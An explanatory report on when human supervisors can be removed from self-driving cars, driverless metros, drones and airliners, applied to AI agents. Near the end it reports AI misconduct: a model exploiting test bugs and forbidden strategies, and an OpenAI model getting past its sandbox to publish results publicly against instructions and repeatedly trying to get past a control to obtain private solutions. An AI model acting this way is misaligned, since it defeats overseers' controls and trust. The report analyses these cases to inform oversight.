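Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A car with an attentive safety driver is therefore not travelling autonomously, even if the driver never intervenes.

To authorise a vehicle, the government must find that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The Act bases the safety principles for that decision on the standard of careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than the average driver's. The authorisation also states whether each self-driving feature needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who can take over when prompted. If nobody fills that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. To remove the user-in-charge, a company would have to get its authorisation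 changed, even if it didn't change the software. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists two instruments: a UN Regulation, under which national authorities approve vehicle types, and a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the core of the rules as a safety case and a safety management system, which means the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life.

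At the forum's March session, Japan's representative said the UN drafts depended more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a report published by GlobalAutoRegs. A fixed pass/fail test is easier to enforce, but a company can tune its vehicle to pass it. Judging a safety case takes expertise that smaller countries' authorities may not have. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, welcomed the rules but warned against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

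### Waymo: evidence before and after

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, began driving on public roads near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel in 2017 and opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. Arizona did not require a permit based on test results, so the decision to remove the safety driver was essentially Waymo's.

That month Waymo published its evidence, which covered 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles. For each time a safety driver had taken over, Waymo's engineers simulated what would have happened otherwise. The record contained 47 collisions or other contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. Waymo judged that none of them would have caused severe or life-threatening injuries.

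The main difficulty in removing a safety driver is that the car's good record may be partly due to her. Waymo addressed this by simulating what would have happened without her takeovers, which let it estimate what she had prevented. The estimate depended on the accuracy of a simulator that Waymo had built itself, but it was much better evidence of how safe the car would be without her than a low crash rate with a driver on board.

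California moved more slowly. The DMV gave Waymo its first driverless testing permit in October 2018 and allowed driverless deployment in November 2022. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. The city had objected, and its fire department had complained that the cars were blocking its crews.

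Waymo's later evidence comes from driverless operation. In a 2025 paper, researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury. The second figure is based on very few crashes, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger. The researchers worked for Waymo, and they had to adjust the human figures because people don't report every crash. Still, the mileage is large, and outsiders can check much of the work because the crash reports are public.

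Nobody could have had this evidence in 2020, and the low overall crash rate did not reveal every problem that came up later. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses, including in Austin, where Waymo had begun service that year.

### Cruise: a permit suspended

Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors, expanded its service in stages. In September 2021 the DMV allowed it to deploy driverless cars in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. In August 2023 the commission voted to let it operate throughout the city at all hours. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

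On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her before stopping. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A safety driver would very probably have known that someone was under the car.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October after finding that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said the company had not told them about the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise said it had tried to show them the full video. An outside law firm later found that a poor internet connection had interfered and that staff had not pointed out what the video contained.

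Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers during the suspension, so California could return the company to supervised testing without banning its cars entirely. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. It resumed supervised driving in other cities in 2024, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

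The case shows why a regulator can't rely only on the company's account when restoring or widening a permit. It also shows that a job safety drivers do without written instructions can involve more than is obvious. California's 2026 list of safety-case elements includes the vehicle's response after a crash.

### Aurora and Tesla: people who stay on board

Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in late April 2025. The company approved the step itself, based on its own safety case and about three million supervised miles. That is six times what California now requires of a truck company before driverless testing, but Texas had set no minimum mileage.

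Less than three weeks later, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. Paccar, which built the trucks, had requested this because they contained prototype parts. Aurora said the observer would not drive and was not needed for the truck to operate safely. In early 2026, it reported more than 250,000 driverless miles with no collisions that it attributed to its system.

Whether these miles count as driverless depends on what the observer was allowed to do and what she did, not on which seat she sat in. They are good evidence if she never touched the controls and the truck never relied on her. If she could step in, an assessor would need to know how often she did.

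Tesla's service in Austin opened on 22 June 2025 with a small fleet and an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. Nobody was in the driver's seat, but the employee watched the road and could stop the car, so under the British definition the cars would not have been travelling autonomously. In September, Tesla moved the monitor to the driver's seat for trips on motorways. On 22 January 2026, it began offering some rides with no monitor in the car.

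Tesla made each of these decisions itself and did not publish a safety case or a crash comparison like Waymo's before removing the monitors. By then it had reported about 14 crashes in Austin to federal regulators, but asked them to keep the descriptions confidential. Because the fleet was small and its mileage uncertain, outsiders could tell neither whether the monitors had been preventing crashes nor whether the cars were ready to run without them. In California, where Tesla only had a permit for testing with a driver, its ride service kept a person at the wheel.

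### The person may have moved

Driverless services still employ people to help the vehicles, usually from an office. California's rules distinguish remote drivers, who steer or brake in real time, from remote assistants, who leave the driving to the software. An assistant gives the vehicle information or a new goal, for example by confirming that it may drive around a parked lorry.

A safety driver watches one vehicle all the time, whereas remote assistants share a fleet. In 2023 Cruise said it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that its cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any moment for about 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. The two companies may count differently, and more cars per assistant can mean the cars need less help.

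The ratio is safe only if requests arrive at different times. In a hypothetical fleet of 600 cars, each car needs two minutes of help every two hours. That makes 300 requests an hour, enough to keep 10 assistants busy, so a team of 20 is busy only half the time. If something causes every car to ask for help once every ten minutes, the fleet needs 120 assistants, six times as many as it has.

Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from an assistant. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were slow, and stationary cars added to the congestion. A test of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this problem.

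California requires a company to describe how it decides how many remote assistants to have available, and to report the average and maximum delay on the connection. Police and firefighters must be able to reach someone within 30 seconds. But the rules don't limit the number of vehicles per assistant. Once a service is running, the company must tell the department about changes to its remote staff within 10 business days, but a change in their number is not one of the seven kinds of change that need approval. A company could therefore double its fleet without adding assistants and keep its permit, unless the department stepped in. If the safety case relies on help arriving within a certain time, the baseline should include the number of vehicles per assistant.

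### What carries over to software agents

Waymo's replay method would also work well for the retailer. The retailer can use its log of the proposals the clerk rejected to work out how much each would have cost if the agent had paid it. It also has to check a sample of the proposals she approved to find the errors she missed. Waymo needed this second check less because a missed driving error sometimes causes a visible collision, while a wrong refund may never be noticed.

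California's list of changes is also easy to adapt. A company can require approval for any change that goes beyond the agent's baseline, and compare each change with the last approved version, as California does for speed. The company should also keep the old approval step working, so that it can go back to that step after an incident.

Other parts of the approach transfer badly to AI agents. Driving is one task, so exposure can reasonably be measured in miles on a given type of road. An agent's actions have no comparable unit, because 50,000 correct summaries are no evidence that it will make a bank transfer correctly. A coding agent may meet a new task every day, which makes its operational domain much harder to describe than a vehicle's. Some of the people who send it text are also trying to deceive it. Human crash statistics go back a century, but few companies know how often their clerks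 issue a wrong refund, so most have no similar standard for an agent to beat.

A vehicle that can't continue can usually stop at the roadside, although in the Cruise crash, trying to do so caused more harm. Some software agents can stop more safely than a vehicle, such as one that issues refunds, because a refund can wait. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave both copies unusable, so its safety case has to specify where it can stop.

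The largest difference is that usually no authority licenses AI agents, as one does for railways, aviation and automated vehicles in California. A retailer that removes its clerk needs nobody's permission, much like Aurora and Tesla in Texas in 2025. The retailer can imitate part of California's system by giving the decision to someone who doesn't benefit from faster refunds and who can bring the clerk back. But that person would still work for the retailer and could not take away the company's permit, as the DMV did with Cruise.

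## How were driverless trains and out-of-sight drones approved?

Railway and aviation authorities have often had to decide whether a vehicle can run without the person who used to drive or watch it. They usually require the new arrangement to be at least as safe as the old one. Several metro lines have met that standard, and drones have met it for particular flights. A proposal to leave one pilot alone at the controls of an airliner hasn't met it so far.

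### Grades of automation on the railway

The international standard IEC 62290 sorts urban trains into five grades of automation, based on which functions are performed by staff and which by equipment.

| Function | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping trains apart | Staff | Equipment | Equipment | Equipment | Equipment |
| Keeping to a safe speed | Driver | Driver, partly supervised by equipment | Equipment | Equipment | Equipment |
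| Accelerating and braking | Driver | Driver | Equipment | Equipment | Equipment |
| Watching for people and obstacles on the track | Driver | Driver | Driver | Equipment | Equipment |
| Operating doors and checking that it is safe to leave | Staff | Staff | Staff | Attendant | Equipment |
| Detecting and handling emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Attendant | Equipment and control-room staff |

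At grade 0 the driver drives by sight, like a tram driver in a street. At grade 2 the train drives itself between stations, while the driver closes the doors, starts the train and watches the track. London's Victoria line has worked roughly this way since 1968. At grade 3 nobody has to watch from the front, but an attendant travels on the train, as on London's Docklands Light Railway. A grade 4 train can run with no staff on board.

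A grade 2 train accelerates and brakes by itself, but its driver still does the jobs that nobody has built equipment for. Removing her from the cab is therefore a much larger step than automating the brakes was.

These grades are more useful for safety than the autonomy levels for AI agents because they specify which functions the equipment must perform, whereas the agent levels describe the user's role. A metro company that wants to move up a grade can therefore look up which functions its equipment must take over.

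A second standard, IEC 62267, deals with the hazards at grades 3 and 4. It covers only the safety requirements that make up for the absence of a driver or attendant. For the hazard of a passenger falling onto the track, possible safeguards include doors along the platform edge and sensors that detect the fall. The metro company chooses between them after analysing the hazards on its own line. An accompanying technical report provides a general hazard analysis that each company can build on.

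### Converting Paris Metro line 1

Line 1 opened in 1900 and is the oldest line on the Paris Metro. When its operator, RATP, converted it to unattended trains, it had 25 stations and carried 725,000 passengers a day, according to Railway Technology's *Paris launches driverless trains on Metro Line 1*. RATP already had experience of grade 4 from line 14, which had been fully automated since it opened in 1998 (Jampala, 2011, *Paris Metro sets the pace*). Unlike line 14, which was new, line 1 already had open platforms, drivers and a full timetable.

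RATP's board approved the project in April 2004 and the regional transport authority approved it that December, according to Intelligent Transport's *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation*. These decisions launched the work but did not authorise a driverless service. French law applied because the EU's test for significant railway changes doesn't cover metros. Under a 2003 decree, a company that substantially modifies a metro must submit safety files, have an approved outside expert assess them and obtain the state's authorisation before carrying passengers. The modified system must be at least as safe overall as the existing system or comparable ones.

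Contractors fitted 954 half-height doors along the platforms, working at night so that the line could stay open. ClearSy's *Opening and closing Screen Doors Line 1 Paris* (2020) explains that the contractors first had to reinforce the old platforms. RATP also adapted its existing trains to work with the doors, so the doors came into use while every train still had a driver. This meant RATP could find faults in the doors before relying on them.

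The doors replaced one of the driver's tasks, watching for people on the track at stations. A new train control system took over the driving. Cameras and communication links let staff in a control centre see the platforms and talk to passengers. UITP (2010), the international public transport association, reports that the control centre opened on 30 May 2010 and that RATP expected to run the first automatic train in June 2011. The first automatic trains carried passengers in November 2011.

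For about 13 months, driven and unattended trains shared the line so that RATP could convert it without closing it. This also meant that RATP didn't have to rely on the unattended trains for the whole service on the first day. *AUTOMATISATION INTEGRALE DE LA LIGNE 1*, a research paper on the project, had described a plan for two years of mixed running and presented simulations of how to manage both kinds of train inside the terminal stations. By mid-December 2012, every train was unattended.

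An RATP manager later told ITS International that operation on line 1 was stable. RATP went on to spend €480 million converting line 4, which carries 700,000 passengers a day. Railway Gazette reports that the company's chief executive called this harder than converting line 1.

These accounts come mainly from the operator and describe the service more than accidents. Even a drop in accidents would be hard to interpret, because platform doors prevent falls onto the track whether or not the train has a driver. To measure the effect of removing the driver, RATP would have to compare unattended trains with driven trains on the same line after it had fitted the doors.

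Nuremberg finished converting its U2 line to driverless trains in January 2010. Instead of installing platform doors, it kept the platforms open and added sensors that detect a person on the track and stop the trains.

A system that replaces a person can also create new hazards. With platform doors, for example, someone can get caught between them and the train's doors. A passenger was caught this way and died in Shanghai in January 2022, on a line built for driverless trains. The RATP manager also described gaps between train and platform as a challenge on line 1. A company that replaces a person therefore has to assess the hazards the replacement creates as well as the ones it was meant to remove.

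### What a drone pilot sees

American rules on small commercial drones, known as Part 107, date from 2016. They generally require someone to keep the drone in sight, and the pilot's view of it serves four purposes:

- knowing where the drone is
- judging its height, direction and angle
- looking out for other aircraft and hazards
- making sure that it doesn't endanger people or property.

Onboard navigation and a radio link can do the first two jobs, often better than a pilot watching a distant drone. Population maps help with the fourth, although they don't show temporary crowds. The hardest job to replace is looking out for other aircraft. It requires a detect-and-avoid system, which finds nearby traffic by radio signals, radar or cameras and steers the drone away. A system that only receives position broadcasts won't detect aircraft that don't transmit them, such as some gliders and old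 aeroplanes.

FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that the requirement to keep a drone in sight severely limits its range. A company that wants to inspect a long pipeline has to post observers along the route or get permission to fly out of sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has so far given that permission case by case, through waivers and exemptions, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026).

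A recent approval shows how narrow these permissions can be. dpa-AFX's *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (November 2026) reported that the FAA had allowed the company Skyways to fly its V2 aircraft from a Shell site in Louisiana to one of Shell's offshore platforms. The aircraft was to inspect a pipeline route on the way and simulate a delivery at the platform.

Individual approval lets a regulator examine one aircraft, route and purpose closely, but it's slow when thousands of companies apply. The American business aviation association quotes a defender of general rules who accepts waivers for young industries but says they are "never a long-term solution" (NBAA, 2025). A company's safety staff would face the same difficulty if they had to approve every task for every AI agent.

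### The proposed Part 108

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, general rules for flying drones out of sight. Operators would need a permit for lower-risk flights or, after a more thorough FAA review, a certificate for larger or riskier operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. The proposal also changes who is responsible. Drone U's *New FAA Regulations*, a training company's guide, describes an operations supervisor with final authority over the safety of a whole fleet and a flight coordinator who provides tactical oversight.

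The main dispute is about who should watch for other aircraft when the drone's pilot can't. Under the proposal, drones would give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but in much of the airspace they would have the right of way over crewed aircraft that don't. Pilots of crewed aircraft would thus take on part of the drone pilot's job, because they would have to carry a transmitter or keep clear of small drones that are hard to see.

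Many of them objected. More than half of the roughly 3,100 substantive comments on the proposal concerned right of way, according to DroneXL (2026), and the FAA reopened the comment period twice. The second time, it asked specifically about right of way, position broadcasts and detect-and-avoid systems, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*.

Part 108 is still not in force. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), but its text was not public. The review was still unfinished on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline of 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Companies need individual permission until the rule takes effect. The final text may treat right of way differently from the proposal.

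The retailer could similarly give customers part of the refund clerk's job without noticing, by removing her and relying on them to report mistakes. Customers will probably complain about refunds that are too small, but they have less reason to report ones that are too large.

### A worked example of the European method

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is the EU's general method for assessing drone flights that are too risky for its simplest category but don't need the full certification of an airliner. JARUS (2024), a group of aviation authorities, published version 2.5, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted it in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

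SORA aims to make drones no more dangerous to bystanders than crewed aviation. It targets fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For midair collisions, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly avoid each other by sight, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

Suppose an operator wants to inspect a power line across farmland with a drone that is 2 metres wide and has a top speed of 30 metres per second. The ground risk depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below. If the most densely populated part of the area has 40 people per square kilometre, the ground risk class is 4. Each class represents roughly ten times as much risk as the one below it. The operator could lower the class, for example by fitting a good parachute, but here it doesn't.

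The air risk class runs from a, where crewed aircraft almost never fly, to d, where the drone is likely to meet them. Suppose the airspace over the power line is class c. EASA's table combines the air and ground risk classes into one of six assurance levels, from I to VI. Higher levels require stronger safeguards and evidence.

| | Drone in sight | Drone out of sight | Out of sight, at quiet hours |
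|---|---|---|---|
| Ground risk class | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Air risk class | c, reduced to b | c | c, reduced to b |
| What avoids other aircraft | The pilot's eyes | A medium-grade system | A low-grade system |
| Assurance level | III | IV | III |
| Evidence about the design | The authority may accept the designer's statement | EASA must verify it | The authority may accept the designer's statement |

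While the pilot can see the drone, SORA lowers the air risk class by one and lets her avoid collisions by sight. When she can't, the operator loses that reduction and needs a detect-and-avoid system. The assurance level then rises from III to IV, at which EASA itself has to verify the drone's design. If the operator can show that few crewed aircraft fly in the area at certain hours, it can limit flights to those hours and return to level III. A parachute wouldn't lower the level, because it reduces only the ground risk, and in air risk class c the level stays at IV however low the ground risk is.

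The level assigned to a flight can depend heavily on the population data used. Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* describes an out-of-sight flight over an area that fits the description "lightly populated", for which EASA's table would give level III. The population map includes a denser square in that area, which raises the flight to level IV. Operators have an incentive to pick the source that gives the lower level, so EASA advises authorities to designate the maps.

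SORA also rates each safeguard on how much it reduces risk and how certain that reduction is, then uses the lower rating. A detect-and-avoid system counts as a weak safeguard if the only evidence that it works well is the manufacturer's word. By the same rule, an untested automated refund check would count as weak, however good its design.

The authorisation covers the operation and safeguards it describes. If either changes significantly, the operator must apply for an updated authorisation. An operator that dropped its observers or its quiet hours would therefore need new permission, even if it kept the same drone.

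### One pilot in the cruise

Airliners in Europe must have at least two pilots. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which would allow airlines to carry fewer pilots on long flights. EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* set up work on possible rules, on the condition that flights would remain as safe as they are with two pilots at the controls.

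EASA commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace centres. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) began with a list of situations that two pilots handle together, such as a fuel leak, a sick passenger or an unexpected change of speed. For each, they asked what would happen if the second pilot were asleep. They drew on earlier research, interviews, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

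One of the second pilot's jobs is to notice if the first becomes ill. In an older simulation, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to detect subtle incapacitation. The study found no instrument that could match a colleague at detecting all the possible signs, such as sweating, odd inputs or incoherent speech. A member of the cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but that is much slower, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

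Pilots also check each other's decisions. Equipment might check some predictable tasks, but the study found nothing that could check all of them. In one simulator session, a pilot alone at the controls chose an unsuitable airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot came back.

The sleeping pilot would still be on board, but might not be much help at first, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person without an oxygen mask can think clearly for only about 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

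The study also considered toilet breaks. The pilot flying would have to stay belted in for periods that the experiments assumed to be 150 minutes, but healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between them on average. On every long flight, the second pilot makes it possible for the other to leave the cockpit, a safety function that no flight manual lists.

Some results favoured the proposal. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just ended a period with one pilot at the controls. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so the test left out the most dangerous moment. Existing guidance already lets pilots nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, so having one pilot alone at the controls isn't entirely new, but the proposal would make these periods about three times as long. In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high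 fatigue during these periods, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They couldn't assess the systems that were supposed to do the second pilot's work because the manufacturers had not given them the details. They didn't prove that the arrangement was less safe, but under a test of equivalent safety, missing evidence counts against the company that wants the change.

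The report expresses its authors' opinion, not EASA's official position. EASA was still working on the rules and had not turned down an application. In January 2025 it had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. In June, AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reported that the agency was pausing the work until cockpit systems could provide the safety of a second pilot. EASA is now concentrating on "smart cockpit" technology for crews of two. If the technology works, regulators will have evidence of that from flights that still have both pilots. Aviation regulators have widened permissions because of a good track record before, as with long-distance flights on two engines.

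### Replacing the refund clerk, job by job

The metro standards, SORA and the airliner study share a method. Somebody lists the person's functions, identifies what will perform each one after the change, and checks that it will do so at least as well. For the refund clerk, the list might look like this:

| What the clerk does | What could replace it | How to test the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects wrong refunds | An automated check | Plant wrong refunds |
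| Limits the pace, because she can only read so fast | A cap on refunds per hour | Submit a burst of claims |
| Notices the same odd wording in several complaints | A search for similar complaints | Replay a past fraud |
| Tells the IT team when the order system shows wrong prices | An alarm when refunds for one product jump | Enter a wrong price in a test copy |
| Stops the agent when something looks wrong | A manager on call | Call her at 3 a.m. and time her response |

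Only the first row is likely to appear in the clerk's job description. To find the others, the retailer could watch her work, read her messages to colleagues and review past incidents. It could also run the replacements for several weeks while she still approves every refund, as RATP did with its platform doors. Whenever she does something useful that isn't in the table, the retailer adds a row. If it is still adding rows in the final week, it's too early for her to leave.

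The replacements must also work together. At 3 a.m. the alarm may go off correctly and the manager may answer within a minute, but she'll need longer to work out what the agent has been doing. Like the waking pilot, she needs a summary of what has happened, and the agent must not make any more payments while she reads it.

### Agents with open-ended tasks

The method works best when the job has clear limits. IEC 62267 applies only to trains on their own track, where no cars or cyclists can cross. Paris also put doors between the passengers and the track, so the equipment that replaced the driver had fewer hazards to detect. A company can similarly restrict an agent to a few tools and one kind of task. But a coding agent or a general office assistant is useful largely because people can give it work that nobody planned for.

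The airliner study repeatedly found that nobody could write detailed criteria for when to wake the second pilot, because the answer depended on the flight and on the state of the pilot at the controls. Flying is much more predictable than office work, so a company would find it at least as hard to write a complete list of situations in which a coding agent should stop and ask.

SORA suggests a partial way around this problem. It assesses a flight by the drone's size and speed and who might be underneath, and largely ignores the flight's purpose. A company could likewise list what an agent can affect instead of every task it might receive. The list would be finite, covering the agent's accounts, tools and irreversible actions. For each one, the company can ask what the approver used to prevent and what prevents it now.

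This list has weaknesses that SORA's doesn't. Physics limits where a drone can come down, and SORA estimates the surrounding area at risk from how far the drone can fly in three minutes at full speed, within set limits. An agent that can write and run its own programs has no comparable limit unless its environment imposes one. It can also combine harmless permissions into a harmful result, so the company would have to examine combinations as well. Their number grows quickly, and 20 permissions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

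The list will be incomplete. If the company still requires approval for every unlisted action, a gap in the list only interrupts the agent, whereas removing approval altogether would let the agent act with nothing in the person's place. With approval still required for unlisted actions, a coding agent could run tests and edit its own working copy unattended, because the company has replaced the reviewer for those actions, but it would have to wait for an engineer before doing anything unlisted. The company would therefore save less time than it hoped, much as a grade 3 train still needs an attendant.

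## Can an agent become more autonomous without any change of settings?

Suppose the retailer lets its refund agent pay up to €100 alone but requires it to refer any complaint it flags as doubtful to the clerk. In the first month, the agent handles 200 refund requests a day and refers 60. The retailer then installs a newer model, which flags fewer complaints as doubtful and refers only 15. The limit, the tools, the hours and the instruction about doubtful cases are unchanged, but the agent now pays 185 refunds a day that nobody has checked, up from 140.

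Effective autonomy is the autonomy an agent exercises in practice, regardless of its settings. A company chooses the settings, but effective autonomy also depends on how the model behaves, how its users behave and what the agent has stored from earlier work. These other factors can all change while the settings stay the same.

### A more capable model

An agent often returns to a person because it is stuck. A model that can't repair a failing program stops and asks for help, and whoever answers also sees the work so far. A better model repairs the program and carries on, so people lose regular chances to step in that no setting had required.

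METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how hard a task a model can finish alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It times skilled people on most of them and estimates the rest. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, *p*, from the time *t* that a person needs. The curve has roughly this form:

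*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

The exponent *b* determines how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length, measured by how long a human takes, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons up to February 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) gives the figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May.

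| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (the first ChatGPT) | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (added May 2026) | About 16 hours |

The highest time-horizon estimates are uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and so had few failures from which to estimate its upper limit. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, so the model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

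Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published newer measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) relays figures from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. According to these figures, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that leading models complete doubles every 3.6 months.

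At that rate, the length grows about tenfold in a year. It would grow a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found for the years since 2019. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so "about a week" is rough. The 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is the last value in the table clearly below METR's limit, though its interval is wide.

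A company can't tell from an agent's time horizon how long the agent can safely work alone. METR stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. Agents also fail half their attempts at tasks at the horizon. For 80% success, the horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was only about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

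Critics doubt that METR's time horizons carry over to ordinary work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores every task, no task involves other agents and few tasks penalize mistakes. In METR's own November tests, AI models designed evaluations, and staff judged none of them useful. Naam compares the horizons with figures from inside two AI companies. He finds that agents have an 80% success rate on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusts the OpenAI figure upwards. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

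A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't guarantee how well the retailer's refund agent will perform. But agents are also completing more real work on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of the company's research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The results differ a lot by type of work, so a company can't use a general benchmark to predict how much less often its own agent will need help. Agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

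### The model that kept trying

In its July report, OpenAI described a general-purpose model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had been released to a limited group inside the company. The model often kept trying when it met restrictions that had made earlier models stop and return to the user.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model got past it and published the results. Earlier models had given up on that step. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and later used the method in their own entries.

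In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. A control blocked its first attempt, but it kept trying. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome.

The tests before deployment missed these failures, perhaps partly because they were too short. A ten-minute test can't reveal a failure that takes an hour to occur, and a longer run gives a model more chances to get past a control. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a model that gives up after three attempts succeeds about 3% of the time, while one that makes 100 attempts succeeds about 63% of the time. The control is the same in both cases, but the safety case had also relied on the model giving up.

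OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that its models forgot instructions more often in long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reads the whole history of a session instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI then restored limited access.

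This evidence is limited because OpenAI gives no catch rate and acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original misbehaviour. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but that claim covers only this model's internal use, and OpenAI made it in the same month that its agents broke into an outside company's systems. The order of events is still a useful precedent, because OpenAI had few users and was watching them, so it could find the failures and withdraw the model before expanding access.

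The retailer has less warning if its vendor replaces the model behind the refund agent. A more capable model can also be less inclined to stay within its task. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi calls OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra highly intelligent but complains that "mission creep" is common. That is one commentator's impression, but a problem-solving benchmark wouldn't detect the behaviour he describes. A company should therefore treat a new model as a possible increase in autonomy, even if no other setting changes.

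### Users who step back

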